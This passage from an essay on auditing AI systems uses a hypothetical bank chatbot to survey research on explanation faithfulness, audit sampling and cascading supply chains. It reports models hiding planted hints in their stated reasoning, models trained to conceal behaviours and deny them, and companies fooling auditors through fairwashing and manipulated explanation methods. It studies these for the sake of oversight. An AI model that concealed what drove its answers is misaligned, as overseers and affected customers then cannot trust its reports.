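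$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two constants give an 80% chance of noticing a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an update raised the rate of unsuitable advice from 1% to 3%, the numerator would be 7.84 × 0.039 and the denominator 0.0004, so the tester would need about 765 runs before the update and 765 after it. A change as blatant as the one in May would be noticeable after a handful of runs.

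When and how an auditor tests the system also matters. A weekly test could miss a fault that lasted 16 hours. The May change affected the bot that replies on X, so someone who tested the same model through xAI's developer interface might have seen nothing unusual.

### How changes combine along the chain

In a working product, these inputs affect one another. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh's paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, uses the term "cascade" for the process by which the parts of an AI system pass inputs and outputs to each other, so that what one part does changes what the next one receives. The paper describes five types of transformation that can happen along the way.

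| Transformation | What it does | How it might appear in the bank's assistant | Would the assembled prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | Current rates, an affordability calculator | Yes, for information it adds to the prompt |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | The system prompt, fine-tuning | The system prompt, but not the fine-tuning |
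| End-user contextual | Adds information about the individual user | Earlier messages, saved preferences | Yes, but not why the software selected them |
| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses material | A filter that blocks parts of an answer | No, if it acts on the answer |
| Presentational | Changes format or arrangement | A template that puts one product at the top | No, if it acts on the answer |

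Neumann and Singh illustrate the cascade with an invented mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late at night from the company's database. It sends the material to an outside AI service, which classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. That classification triggers a crisis plan. The company's server passes the plan and the background to a second model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's passing remark about stress is now on file as a high-priority case with a formal report.

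An explanation of the reply could be entirely accurate and still mislead. It would show that the second model used crisis language because its prompt contained a crisis plan. But the outside service had already made the decision that mattered when it classified the message, and it might have decided differently without the messages about late nights. *Caught in the Cascade*, an earlier version of the argument by Neumann and Singh, adds that such an escalation may sometimes be the right response. A reviewer would have to follow the steps that led to the escalation to judge whether it was right.

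In the example, nobody can follow all of them. The employee sees the message and the reply. The company knows what its database returned but not how the outside service produced its verdict, and the service's operator can't see what the company does with that verdict. The developers of the second model may never learn that it is used this way. Open weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the software around an open model can still be secret.

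Neumann and Singh say three features make these supply chains hard to audit. The first is this limited visibility. The second is that the parts blend together and can't be separated again. A safety filter that works well alone may behave differently after a memory feature has added five paragraphs about the user. The third is that the chain can change from one request to the next. In the chatbot example, a different verdict from the outside service would have sent the message down another path, and AI agents that choose their own tools can assemble a new chain for each task.

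Neumann and Singh argue that current audits miss much of this. An audit of the model would test whether it can recognise distress, and an audit of the finished application would examine the help it offers. The application audit might well reveal that too many employees end up with crisis reports, but not which part of the system was responsible or who should fix it. Neumann and Singh call for systems-oriented audits to complement the existing kinds. Auditors would trace data between parts, vary the configuration to see how behaviour changes, test whether safety features still work in combination, and involve the organisations that run the parts.

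The paper is a research agenda, not a tested method. Its main example is invented, and it doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm that ordinary testing would miss. A company that only wanted to know whether its chatbot escalates too many cases could count them. But the argument holds for assigning responsibility, because the company couldn't tell from a count of false alarms whether to change its database search, replace the outside service or rewrite the crisis plan.

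### Explaining the whole assembled prompt

A defender of explanations could accept all this and propose explaining outputs in terms of everything the model received. *Who is Responsible?* recommends something similar. The Grok case shows the appeal, since an explanation that covered the whole prompt would probably have revealed the cause at once.

Someone would have to save the full text the model receives at the moment of use, including stored memories and tool results, and its parts belong to different organisations. The bank has its own instructions, templates and catalogue, but the model's provider may add instructions above the bank's. Neumann and colleagues could write their own system prompts for their tests but had no access to the providers' underlying ones. According to them, most participants see only what they themselves contribute. The provider may refuse to share the rest, partly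 because publishing a safety instruction can help people get around it. Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before release.

The length of the text is another problem. SHAP needed only four results to score the customer's income and wish for low payments, one for each combination. If a reviewer divided a 20,000-word prompt into just 20 passages, the exact method would need $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, results. In practice the software estimates the scores from a sample of the combinations, which is feasible but less precise. A thousand-word passage is also a crude unit, since one sentence may have caused all the trouble in Grok's replies.

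Even then, as the table shows, the assembled prompt leaves out fine-tuning and anything that edits the answer afterwards. In the mental health example, the last model's prompt would contain the crisis plan but perhaps not the reasons for choosing it. To find those reasons, the reviewers would need the inputs and outputs of every earlier step, which means explaining each step and not just the final output.

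### Prompts nobody has tried

The wider explanation would settle many case claims, but it would still describe only one assembled prompt. Suppose the bank has used three versions of its system prompt, retrieval can return 20 different sets of pages, and customers phrase the same request in 50 ways. That makes 3,000 possible prompts for one question, and the complaint concerns only one of them. Running each prompt 99 times, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 3% of runs, would take 297,000 runs.

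An explanation can suggest where to look among the others, as with the out-of-date catalogue page, but it helps much less with a fault that only an untried prompt would trigger. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and not to confess to them when asked. The best tools for finding these behaviours used other AI models to write widely varied prompts. An auditor who asked one of the 56 models to explain a harmless answer would probably have learned nothing about its hidden behaviour.

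No auditor can try every prompt, so someone has to decide which untried ones matter. Ganesh points out that attackers can test millions of prompts for weaknesses, but that a failure that requires a very unlikely prompt may not be a realistic risk to ordinary users. Ganesh and collaborators have therefore developed AUGMENT, a method that rewrites questions in ways that particular groups of people would plausibly phrase them. Such rewrites are probably the better place to start when auditing a mortgage assistant, since customers have little reason to trick it into giving bad advice but will certainly ask for the same loan in different words.

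## Do explanations of an output report what caused it?

Sampling and changing prompts limit what even an accurate explanation can show, and many explanations are inaccurate. A customer who asks BankGPT why it recommended a variable rate might read, "Because you wanted low monthly payments." This explanation is plausible, meaning it makes sense to a reader. It is faithful only if the customer's wish for low payments pushed the answer towards a variable rate, and nobody can tell from the wording whether it did.

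### How to test an explanation

The basic test is to remove the alleged cause and run the system again. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the effect of a removal as

$$d\big(M(x),\; M(x \setminus \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, $\tilde{x}$ is the part under suspicion, $M$ gives the model's output, and $d$ measures how far the two outputs differ. The bank's reviewers would delete "I want low monthly payments" from the saved prompt. If the chance of the assistant answering "variable" fell from 25% to 10%, the explanation would pass the test. If it stayed at 25%, the explanation would be false, however sensible it sounded. The assistant samples its answers, so the reviewers have to compare probabilities or many runs rather than two single answers.

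A researcher can also run the test in reverse by adding an influence to the prompt, confirming that it changes the answer, and then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Most research on models' stated reasons uses this version, because the researcher knows in advance what a faithful explanation should include.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's stated reasons for an answer cannot be faithful. Those reasons are just more output, whereas a true account of how the answer arose would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). If the model can't access these, Sarkar argues, its explanation can't reflect them, even when one prompt asks for both the answer and the reasons. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes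 from outside the process it seems to explain.

Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

The argument has two weak points. First, an explanation can be correct without special access, as when a colleague correctly guesses why a loan officer turned someone down. Second, models may have some access. When a model explains an answer in the same conversation, it processes the original prompt and answer with the same weights and can use intermediate results from its earlier computations. Only experiments can show whether it does.

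### Planted hints

In the best-known experiment, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a tag that seemed to contain the answer key (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

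Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which made 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted wrong answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models most often acknowledged hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%), and much less often acknowledged hints about what they had supposedly answered before (35.5%).

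These rates depend heavily on how faithfulness is judged. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found 74.4% faithful. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%. The 69.7% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated.

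Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, which would have made the test useless. *Hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that all the models still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them, although GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. But OpenAI lets users see only a summary of its models' reasoning, so some of the omissions may come from the summary. Redwood also couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. The faithfulness score was close to Anthropic's when Claude 3 Opus judged the transcripts, but much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same ones.

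Customers usually see only the final answer, which reveals even less than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The gap is partly due to the prompt, which asked only for a choice among four options and so didn't call for any discussion of sources. But a reviewer who had saved only the final answers would have missed most of the evidence.

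### Influences from retrieved data

The bank's software adds stored profiles and documents, rather than planted hints, to BankGPT customers' prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat such material. They gave 15 models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The information appeared in identical wording in either the user's message or a tool call's result. Among the answers that matched the user's leanings, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

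All 15 models stated this less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when they had a plain summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Some of these answers might have matched the user's leanings by chance, so the study doesn't prove that the information caused each one. But it suggests that stated reasoning is least informative about material customers can't see. That is a serious weakness for an audit, because hidden profiles and retrieved pages are among the first things the bank's reviewers would want to know about.

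### Does leaving out a cause make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A network computes in a vast number of small steps, so any explanation in words omits most of them. They took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

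They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

The distinction between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one is fair, but it doesn't help an auditor much. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts ($1-0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$), but the customer gets only one explanation. If that explanation leaves out the factor that changed the advice, the reviewers will miss the cause either way. They can test a reason the model gives, but they can't conclude that a factor had no effect just because the model didn't mention it.

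### Do models know why they answered as they did?

Hint tests check for a single known influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a broader question, which was whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other answers. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of cases and asked for a choice between two answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

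$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the accuracy of the predictions, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% gains 9 of the 30 percentage points available, for an NSG of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so each model's explanations carried information about how it decides.

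To test whether this information came from inside the model, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which counts against Sarkar's claim that models have no access to their own workings. But the advantage was small. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%, so a model given only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

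Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency from the first explanation alone.

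More direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a Claude model. Lindsey then added this pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so the report must have depended on the internal state. Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time.

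Even a report with some basis can include invented details. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". The model seems to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed a common word.

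Other tests found no such access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature than other models'. A reviewer therefore shouldn't ask BankGPT what its settings were. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a "pain" state that changed how models behaved. In almost every case, the models reported this state no more often than in control runs, although they could be trained to name it without error.

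Training may make models' explanations of themselves more accurate. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. A copy of Llama scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, scored 70.3. But the researchers had to produce the training answers with other interpretability methods, which an auditor would still need to trust.

Sarkar's argument is thus too strong as a claim about what is possible, but current models' access to their own workings is too unreliable for an auditor to simply trust the reasons they give. People have a similar weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices. The bank's auditors would presumably check a loan officer's explanation against the file, and they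 should do the same with BankGPT's.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Sarkar's objection doesn't apply to feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, because they compute their scores from the model's behaviour. But two methods can rank the same parts of a prompt in opposite orders without either being wrong.

Suppose a customer writes, "I earn £38,000. I want low monthly payments and affordable instalments." Without any of these details, the chance of "variable" is 5%. Either payment phrase alone adds 20 percentage points, and both together add no more than that because they mean the same thing. The income always adds 8 points, so the full prompt gives 33%.

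| Method | "low monthly payments" | "affordable instalments" | "I earn £38,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one phrase from the full prompt | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| SHAP | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Simplified LIME, deleting each phrase 10% of the time | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Simplified LIME, deleting each phrase 50% of the time | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Removing one payment phrase changes nothing, because the other is still there. In SHAP's orderings, each payment phrase comes before the other half the time, so it gets 10 of the 20 points. In LIME's random variants, a payment phrase matters only when the other one is missing. It therefore gets 2 points if LIME deletes each phrase 10% of the time, and 10 points if LIME deletes each phrase half the time. The income ranks first or last depending on the method and, within LIME, on how often phrases are deleted.

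In this example, the basic removal test would also wrongly suggest that neither payment phrase mattered, because it removes only one phrase at a time. Together the two phrases account for most of the effect, so reviewers need to remove related phrases together as well as individually.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this kind of disagreement shows that explainable AI lacks foundations. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature-based explanation, and methods such as LIME have settings whose meaning nobody has spelled out. A method can also pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. One test scrambles the model's weights and checks that the explanation changes. Another alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highly, and a third removes them and retrains the model.

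The paper supports this with two surveys. The first used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In the second, 34 researchers and practitioners described their own projects. Of these, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Most still found explanations useful, although people who like these tools may have been more willing to respond.

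Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what task an explanation is for, define the properties it needs, test it on that task and specify what someone can do with the result. They cite counterfactual explanations as a good example, because "the smallest change that would alter the result" is a precise goal. For the bank, this means choosing a method and its settings before looking at the complaint. Otherwise it could try several methods and report whichever one attributed the output to the customer's wording.

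### Citations

Sarkar favours citations of web pages over stated reasons and calls the citations "true explanations", because they rely on sources outside the model that a reader can check. The New York lawyers would have discovered their mistake if they had tried to open the cases.

A model can cite a relevant page for a sentence it would have written without it, perhaps from facts it learned in training. To check, reviewers can remove the page and run the prompt again. If the sentence stays the same, the page probably wasn't needed, though another page in the prompt may have contained the same information.

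Changing a detail on a page is often more informative than removing the page. If the catalogue lists a rate of 4.2%, reviewers can change it to 4.9% in a test copy. An answer that then quotes 4.9% must have used the altered text. The opposite error, where a document influences the answer but isn't cited, is harder to catch. Results from Gema and colleagues suggest this error may be common for user profiles and other material that arrives through tools, so reviewers should test everything in the prompt, not only the cited pages.

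### Three tests for using explanations as evidence

To address these problems, *Who is Responsible?* proposes accepting explanations as audit evidence if they come with results on their fidelity, stability and governance usefulness.

**Fidelity** is a stricter form of the removal test. The reviewer removes or alters the parts of the prompt that the explanation highlights, then does the same to randomly chosen parts of equal size, because deleting almost any text can change a model's answer a little. In the example above, deleting both payment phrases lowers the chance of "variable" from 33% to 13%, while deleting one payment phrase and the income lowers it only to 25%. An explanation that highlighted the two payment phrases would do well on this test.

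**Stability** means that the explanation stays similar when the reviewer makes small changes to the input or uses another random seed. If BankGPT's explanation cites the customer's income on one run and the wish for low payments on the next, at least one of the explanations is probably incomplete. But a stable explanation can still be false. For example, "I considered your needs" would pass this test every time, even if it were untrue. An explanation should also change when a small change in wording changes what drives the answer, as can happen when a paraphrase retrieves a different catalogue page.

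**Governance usefulness** means pairing the explanation with other evidence, including logs of the prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls, and measures of fairness and calibration. One fairness measure is the difference in how often two groups get some outcome. If the assistant recommended the costlier product to 12% of women and 7% of men, the difference would be 5 percentage points. Calibration compares how confident a system is with how often it is right.

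An explanation that passed the fidelity and stability tests would largely answer the objection that explanations don't report causes, at least for claims about which parts of one prompt influenced one answer. But the survey doesn't define a passing score, and it warns that developers may optimise for the appearance of fairness instead of fair outcomes. Passing the third test would help support claims about the whole system, but only because the fairness and calibration figures come from many outputs, and the explanation itself would add little to them.

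Like LIME and SHAP, these tests need the saved prompt and the same model version. The bank's reviewers might have both, but the customer who complained almost certainly does not.

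## Can an outside auditor rely on explanations supplied by the company?

Without the saved prompt and the model, an outsider such as the customer, a consumer group or an auditor depends on whatever explanation the bank provides. A model's explanation can mislead without anyone intending it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found that some explanations left out the influence of social bias. A bank that may owe compensation also has a motive to mislead. Theorists have found, mostly for systems far simpler than a chatbot, that how useful a company's explanations are to an outsider depends heavily on whether the company is honest.

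### What an honest explanation can save

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, studied an auditor who can't see a company's model but can send it made-up cases. For each case, the company returns a yes-or-no decision and an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's age. To measure this, take pairs of cases that differ only in age. The model's sensitivity to age is the share of pairs that get two different decisions:

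$$s = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq f(x')\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $x$ and $x'$ are a randomly chosen pair. A successful auditor always answers "no" if $s$ is zero, and answers "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $s$ is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$.

Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs until the model gives different decisions within a pair. This works for any kind of model and takes on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs. If age changes the decision in 1% of pairs ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one ($\delta = 0.05$), by the same formula as for rare harmful answers.

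An honest counterfactual explanation can replace all of them if the model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and says yes if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if

$$3 \times \text{income} + 4 \times \text{age} > 30$$

with income in tens of thousands of pounds and age in decades. A 20-year-old who earns £40,000 scores 12 + 8 = 20, and the lender says no. The honest counterfactual is the nearest case that the model would approve.

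On a chart of income against age, the cases that score exactly 30 form a straight line, and the shortest route from the applicant's position to that line meets it at a right angle. The weights determine the route's direction, which adds 3 units of income for every 4 units of age. The route reaches the line at an income of £52,000 and an age of 36, which scores 15.6 + 14.4 = 30, and the model approves cases just beyond it. The counterfactual changes the applicant's age, so the model must use age. If the weight on age were zero, the line would run parallel to the age axis and the shortest route would change only income. A single query therefore shows with certainty whether the model uses age, even if age rarely changes a decision.

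Other kinds of explanation save an auditor fewer queries. An anchor is a rule such as "the model rejects applicants over 60 who earn less than £25,000", together with the share of such applicants for whom it holds. Yadav and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, honest anchors give an auditor of a linear classifier no more information than the decisions do. Typical anchors helped in their experiments, as did explanations of decision trees, which list the tests that led to each decision. With a tree of 188 nodes trained on census data, their auditor needed 11 queries on average to detect that the model used a person's sex, compared with 248 for random testing.

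These results assume that the company reports its decisions and explanations truthfully, and that the auditor knows what class of model it uses. The single-query result depends on both assumptions. If the boundary between approval and rejection could be curved, the nearest approved case would show the boundary's direction only near this applicant, and age might matter a great deal for other applicants.

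### Choosing among true explanations

A lender can mislead an auditor without saying anything false. Suppose it tells the 20-year-old, "With an income of £74,000, you would have got the loan." This is true, since 22.2 + 8 = 30.2, and anyone could confirm it by submitting that case. But that case isn't the nearest approved one. An auditor who assumed it was would see that only income had changed and conclude that the model ignores age.

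Even the nearest approved case depends on how the lender measures distance. If it measures age in years instead of decades, one year of age counts as much as £10,000 of income. The model and its decisions stay the same, but the nearest approved case moves to an income of about £72,750 and an age of 20 years and 5 months. A lender that rounds ages to whole years would then report a change in income alone.

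Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the company can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it. They conclude that such explanations are unsuitable for disputes. Everyone wants the most useful explanation in a cooperative context, such as developers looking for a bug, but in an adversarial context, such as a refused loan, the company wants one that nobody can contest.

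They used small public datasets to show how much room a company has:

- **The method.** For one person in a set of census data, SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest.
- **The choice of counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- **The model.** Two models of diabetes gave the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. With two credit models of similar accuracy, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other.
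- **The comparison group.** SHAP measures a person against a reference dataset. In a toy example, switching from the person's own group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the reference data in advance, but the company would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that this choice can change the explanations, and that an examiner would struggle to argue that one accurate model was a less legitimate choice than another.

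A company can also deceive auditors deliberately. Many explanation methods run the model on artificial cases unlike any real applicant, so a company can change the model's behaviour on those cases without changing any real decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that made two such methods, LIME and SHAP, consistently produce fair-looking explanations of a model that discriminated. It also covers "fairwashing", in which a company presents explanations from a second model that makes nearly the same decisions but looks fair. In a 2025 attack called stealthy sampling, the company runs LIME on one set of artificial cases for auditors and another for the people affected.

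These experiments and attacks show what a self-interested company could do, but not how often companies do it. The argument is also weak when BankGPT's own reviewers are looking for faults. Bordt and colleagues accept that a provider has more reason to be truthful when it expects to deal with the same people for years. That probably describes a bank and its regulator better than a bank and a single customer.

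### Can outsiders catch a false explanation?

Suppose rejected loan applicants pool their decisions and explanations to check whether the explanations match the model's behaviour. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases the applicants would need.

They define a local explanation of a case $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. $R_x$ is a region around the case, and $g_x$ is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. For the anchor above, the region contains everyone over 60 who earns less than £25,000, and the rule is "always no". The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree:

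$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\big]$$

If the lender in fact approves one in ten of these applicants, the local loss is 10%. The group can estimate this only if it includes other people who fall in the region. The crucial quantity is therefore the locality, $\lambda$, which is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region used by any of the company's explanations:

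$$\lambda = \inf_x \Pr\big[x' \in R_x\big]$$

If that region covers 5% of applicants, a pool of 1,000 people will have about 50 in it, enough for a rough estimate. If it covers one in a million, the applicant will almost certainly be alone there. The company could then make up any rule that fits this one decision, and nobody in the pool could contradict it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor tries to estimate how many of the company's explanations have a local loss above some tolerance $\gamma$. The auditor allows a relative error of $\varepsilon_1$ in the tolerance and an error of $\varepsilon_2$ in the estimated share. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the larger of the two, they prove that for every auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, as long as the number of cases $n$ satisfies

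$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also give a method that succeeds with high probability and needs, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases. When the permitted errors are small, the exponent in the lower bound is close to 1, so both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$. Halving the smallest region roughly doubles the number of cases.

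The regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine cases spread over three concentric spheres. The model outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat cut. A large ball around a point on the outer sphere also includes much of the middle sphere, and no flat cut separates the curved layers well. A small enough ball avoids this problem but contains hardly any other cases. They prove that with $d$ features, the explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases.

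The proof of the lower bound gives explicit constants at one point, where the auditor can still fail with $1/(2592\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon})$ cases. The numbers below use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the largest region that the sphere example allows.

| Number of features | Share of cases in the region | Number of cases with which the audit can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | about 84,000 |
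| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | about 2 billion |
| 50 | 1 in 2.4 × 10²³ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The last figure is more than a hundred million cases for every person alive. It is only an illustration, because it combines theorems about two kinds of explainer. The lower bound concerns box-shaped regions with a constant answer, and the sphere example concerns balls with linear rules. Real data may also be easier to explain than three nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can be auditable for tables with few features.

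### If the auditor can choose the cases

The lower bound applies to people who can only pool the cases they happen to have. An auditor who may send the model made-up cases can choose ones inside the region, so the region's size matters much less. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri propose checking anchors this way when the company's decisions are true but its explanations may be false. The auditor samples realistic cases from the region and counts how often the rule holds.

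Such a check can take more work than auditing without explanations. By the inequality they use, measuring an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 cases, while 299 random pairs are enough to detect a feature that changes 1% of decisions. They therefore advise an auditor who suspects false anchors to ignore the anchors and test random pairs. Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one can be computationally hard. If the company answers all the auditor's queries with a model other than the one it deploys, the auditor can't detect this from the answers.

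An outside auditor can use a company's explanations to look for faults, but not as evidence that there are none. Bordt and colleagues call explanations useless once an examiner can query the system, but this goes too far, because an explanation that counts against the company is easy to confirm. Suppose the lender's counterfactual changes the applicant's age. The auditor can submit two people who both earn £60,000, one aged 20 and the other 36. They score 26 and 32.4, so the model rejects the first and approves the second, which proves that it uses age whether or not the explanation was honest. An explanation that clears the company is harder to confirm, because one pair with matching decisions is little evidence about the rest.

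Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want a third-party auditor with more access to the model itself. Others have looked for a way to keep the model secret and still make its explanations trustworthy.

### Proof that the company followed the method

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) respond to Bordt and colleagues in *ExpProof* with a cryptographic system. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. The settings of the explanation method are either public or fixed in the same way. With each decision and LIME explanation, the company sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer check that the company followed the agreed method with the committed model, without seeing the weights. The customer also supplies a random number, which the software combines with one the company fixed in advance to generate LIME's artificial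 cases, so the company can't keep drawing new cases until it gets a flattering explanation.

For small neural networks and standard LIME, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. But these networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the datasets had 14 to 23 features. A proof for a chatbot would have to cover many runs of a model with billions of weights, so the method is probably far from practical for chatbots.

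ExpProof prevents a company from swapping models or quietly changing the settings, but it can't stop the company from training the committed model to produce innocent explanations for biased decisions. Cryptographic certificates of other properties have a similar weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a company that sees the test data beforehand can build a model that passes and then fails on new cases, so auditors need test data independent of the model.

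### Would honesty be enough?

Even a correctly computed explanation from an honest company may reveal little about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible. Once the recipient learns the decision, they can eliminate every model that would have decided this case differently. The explanation is informative if it further narrows down how the remaining models could decide a random sample of other cases.

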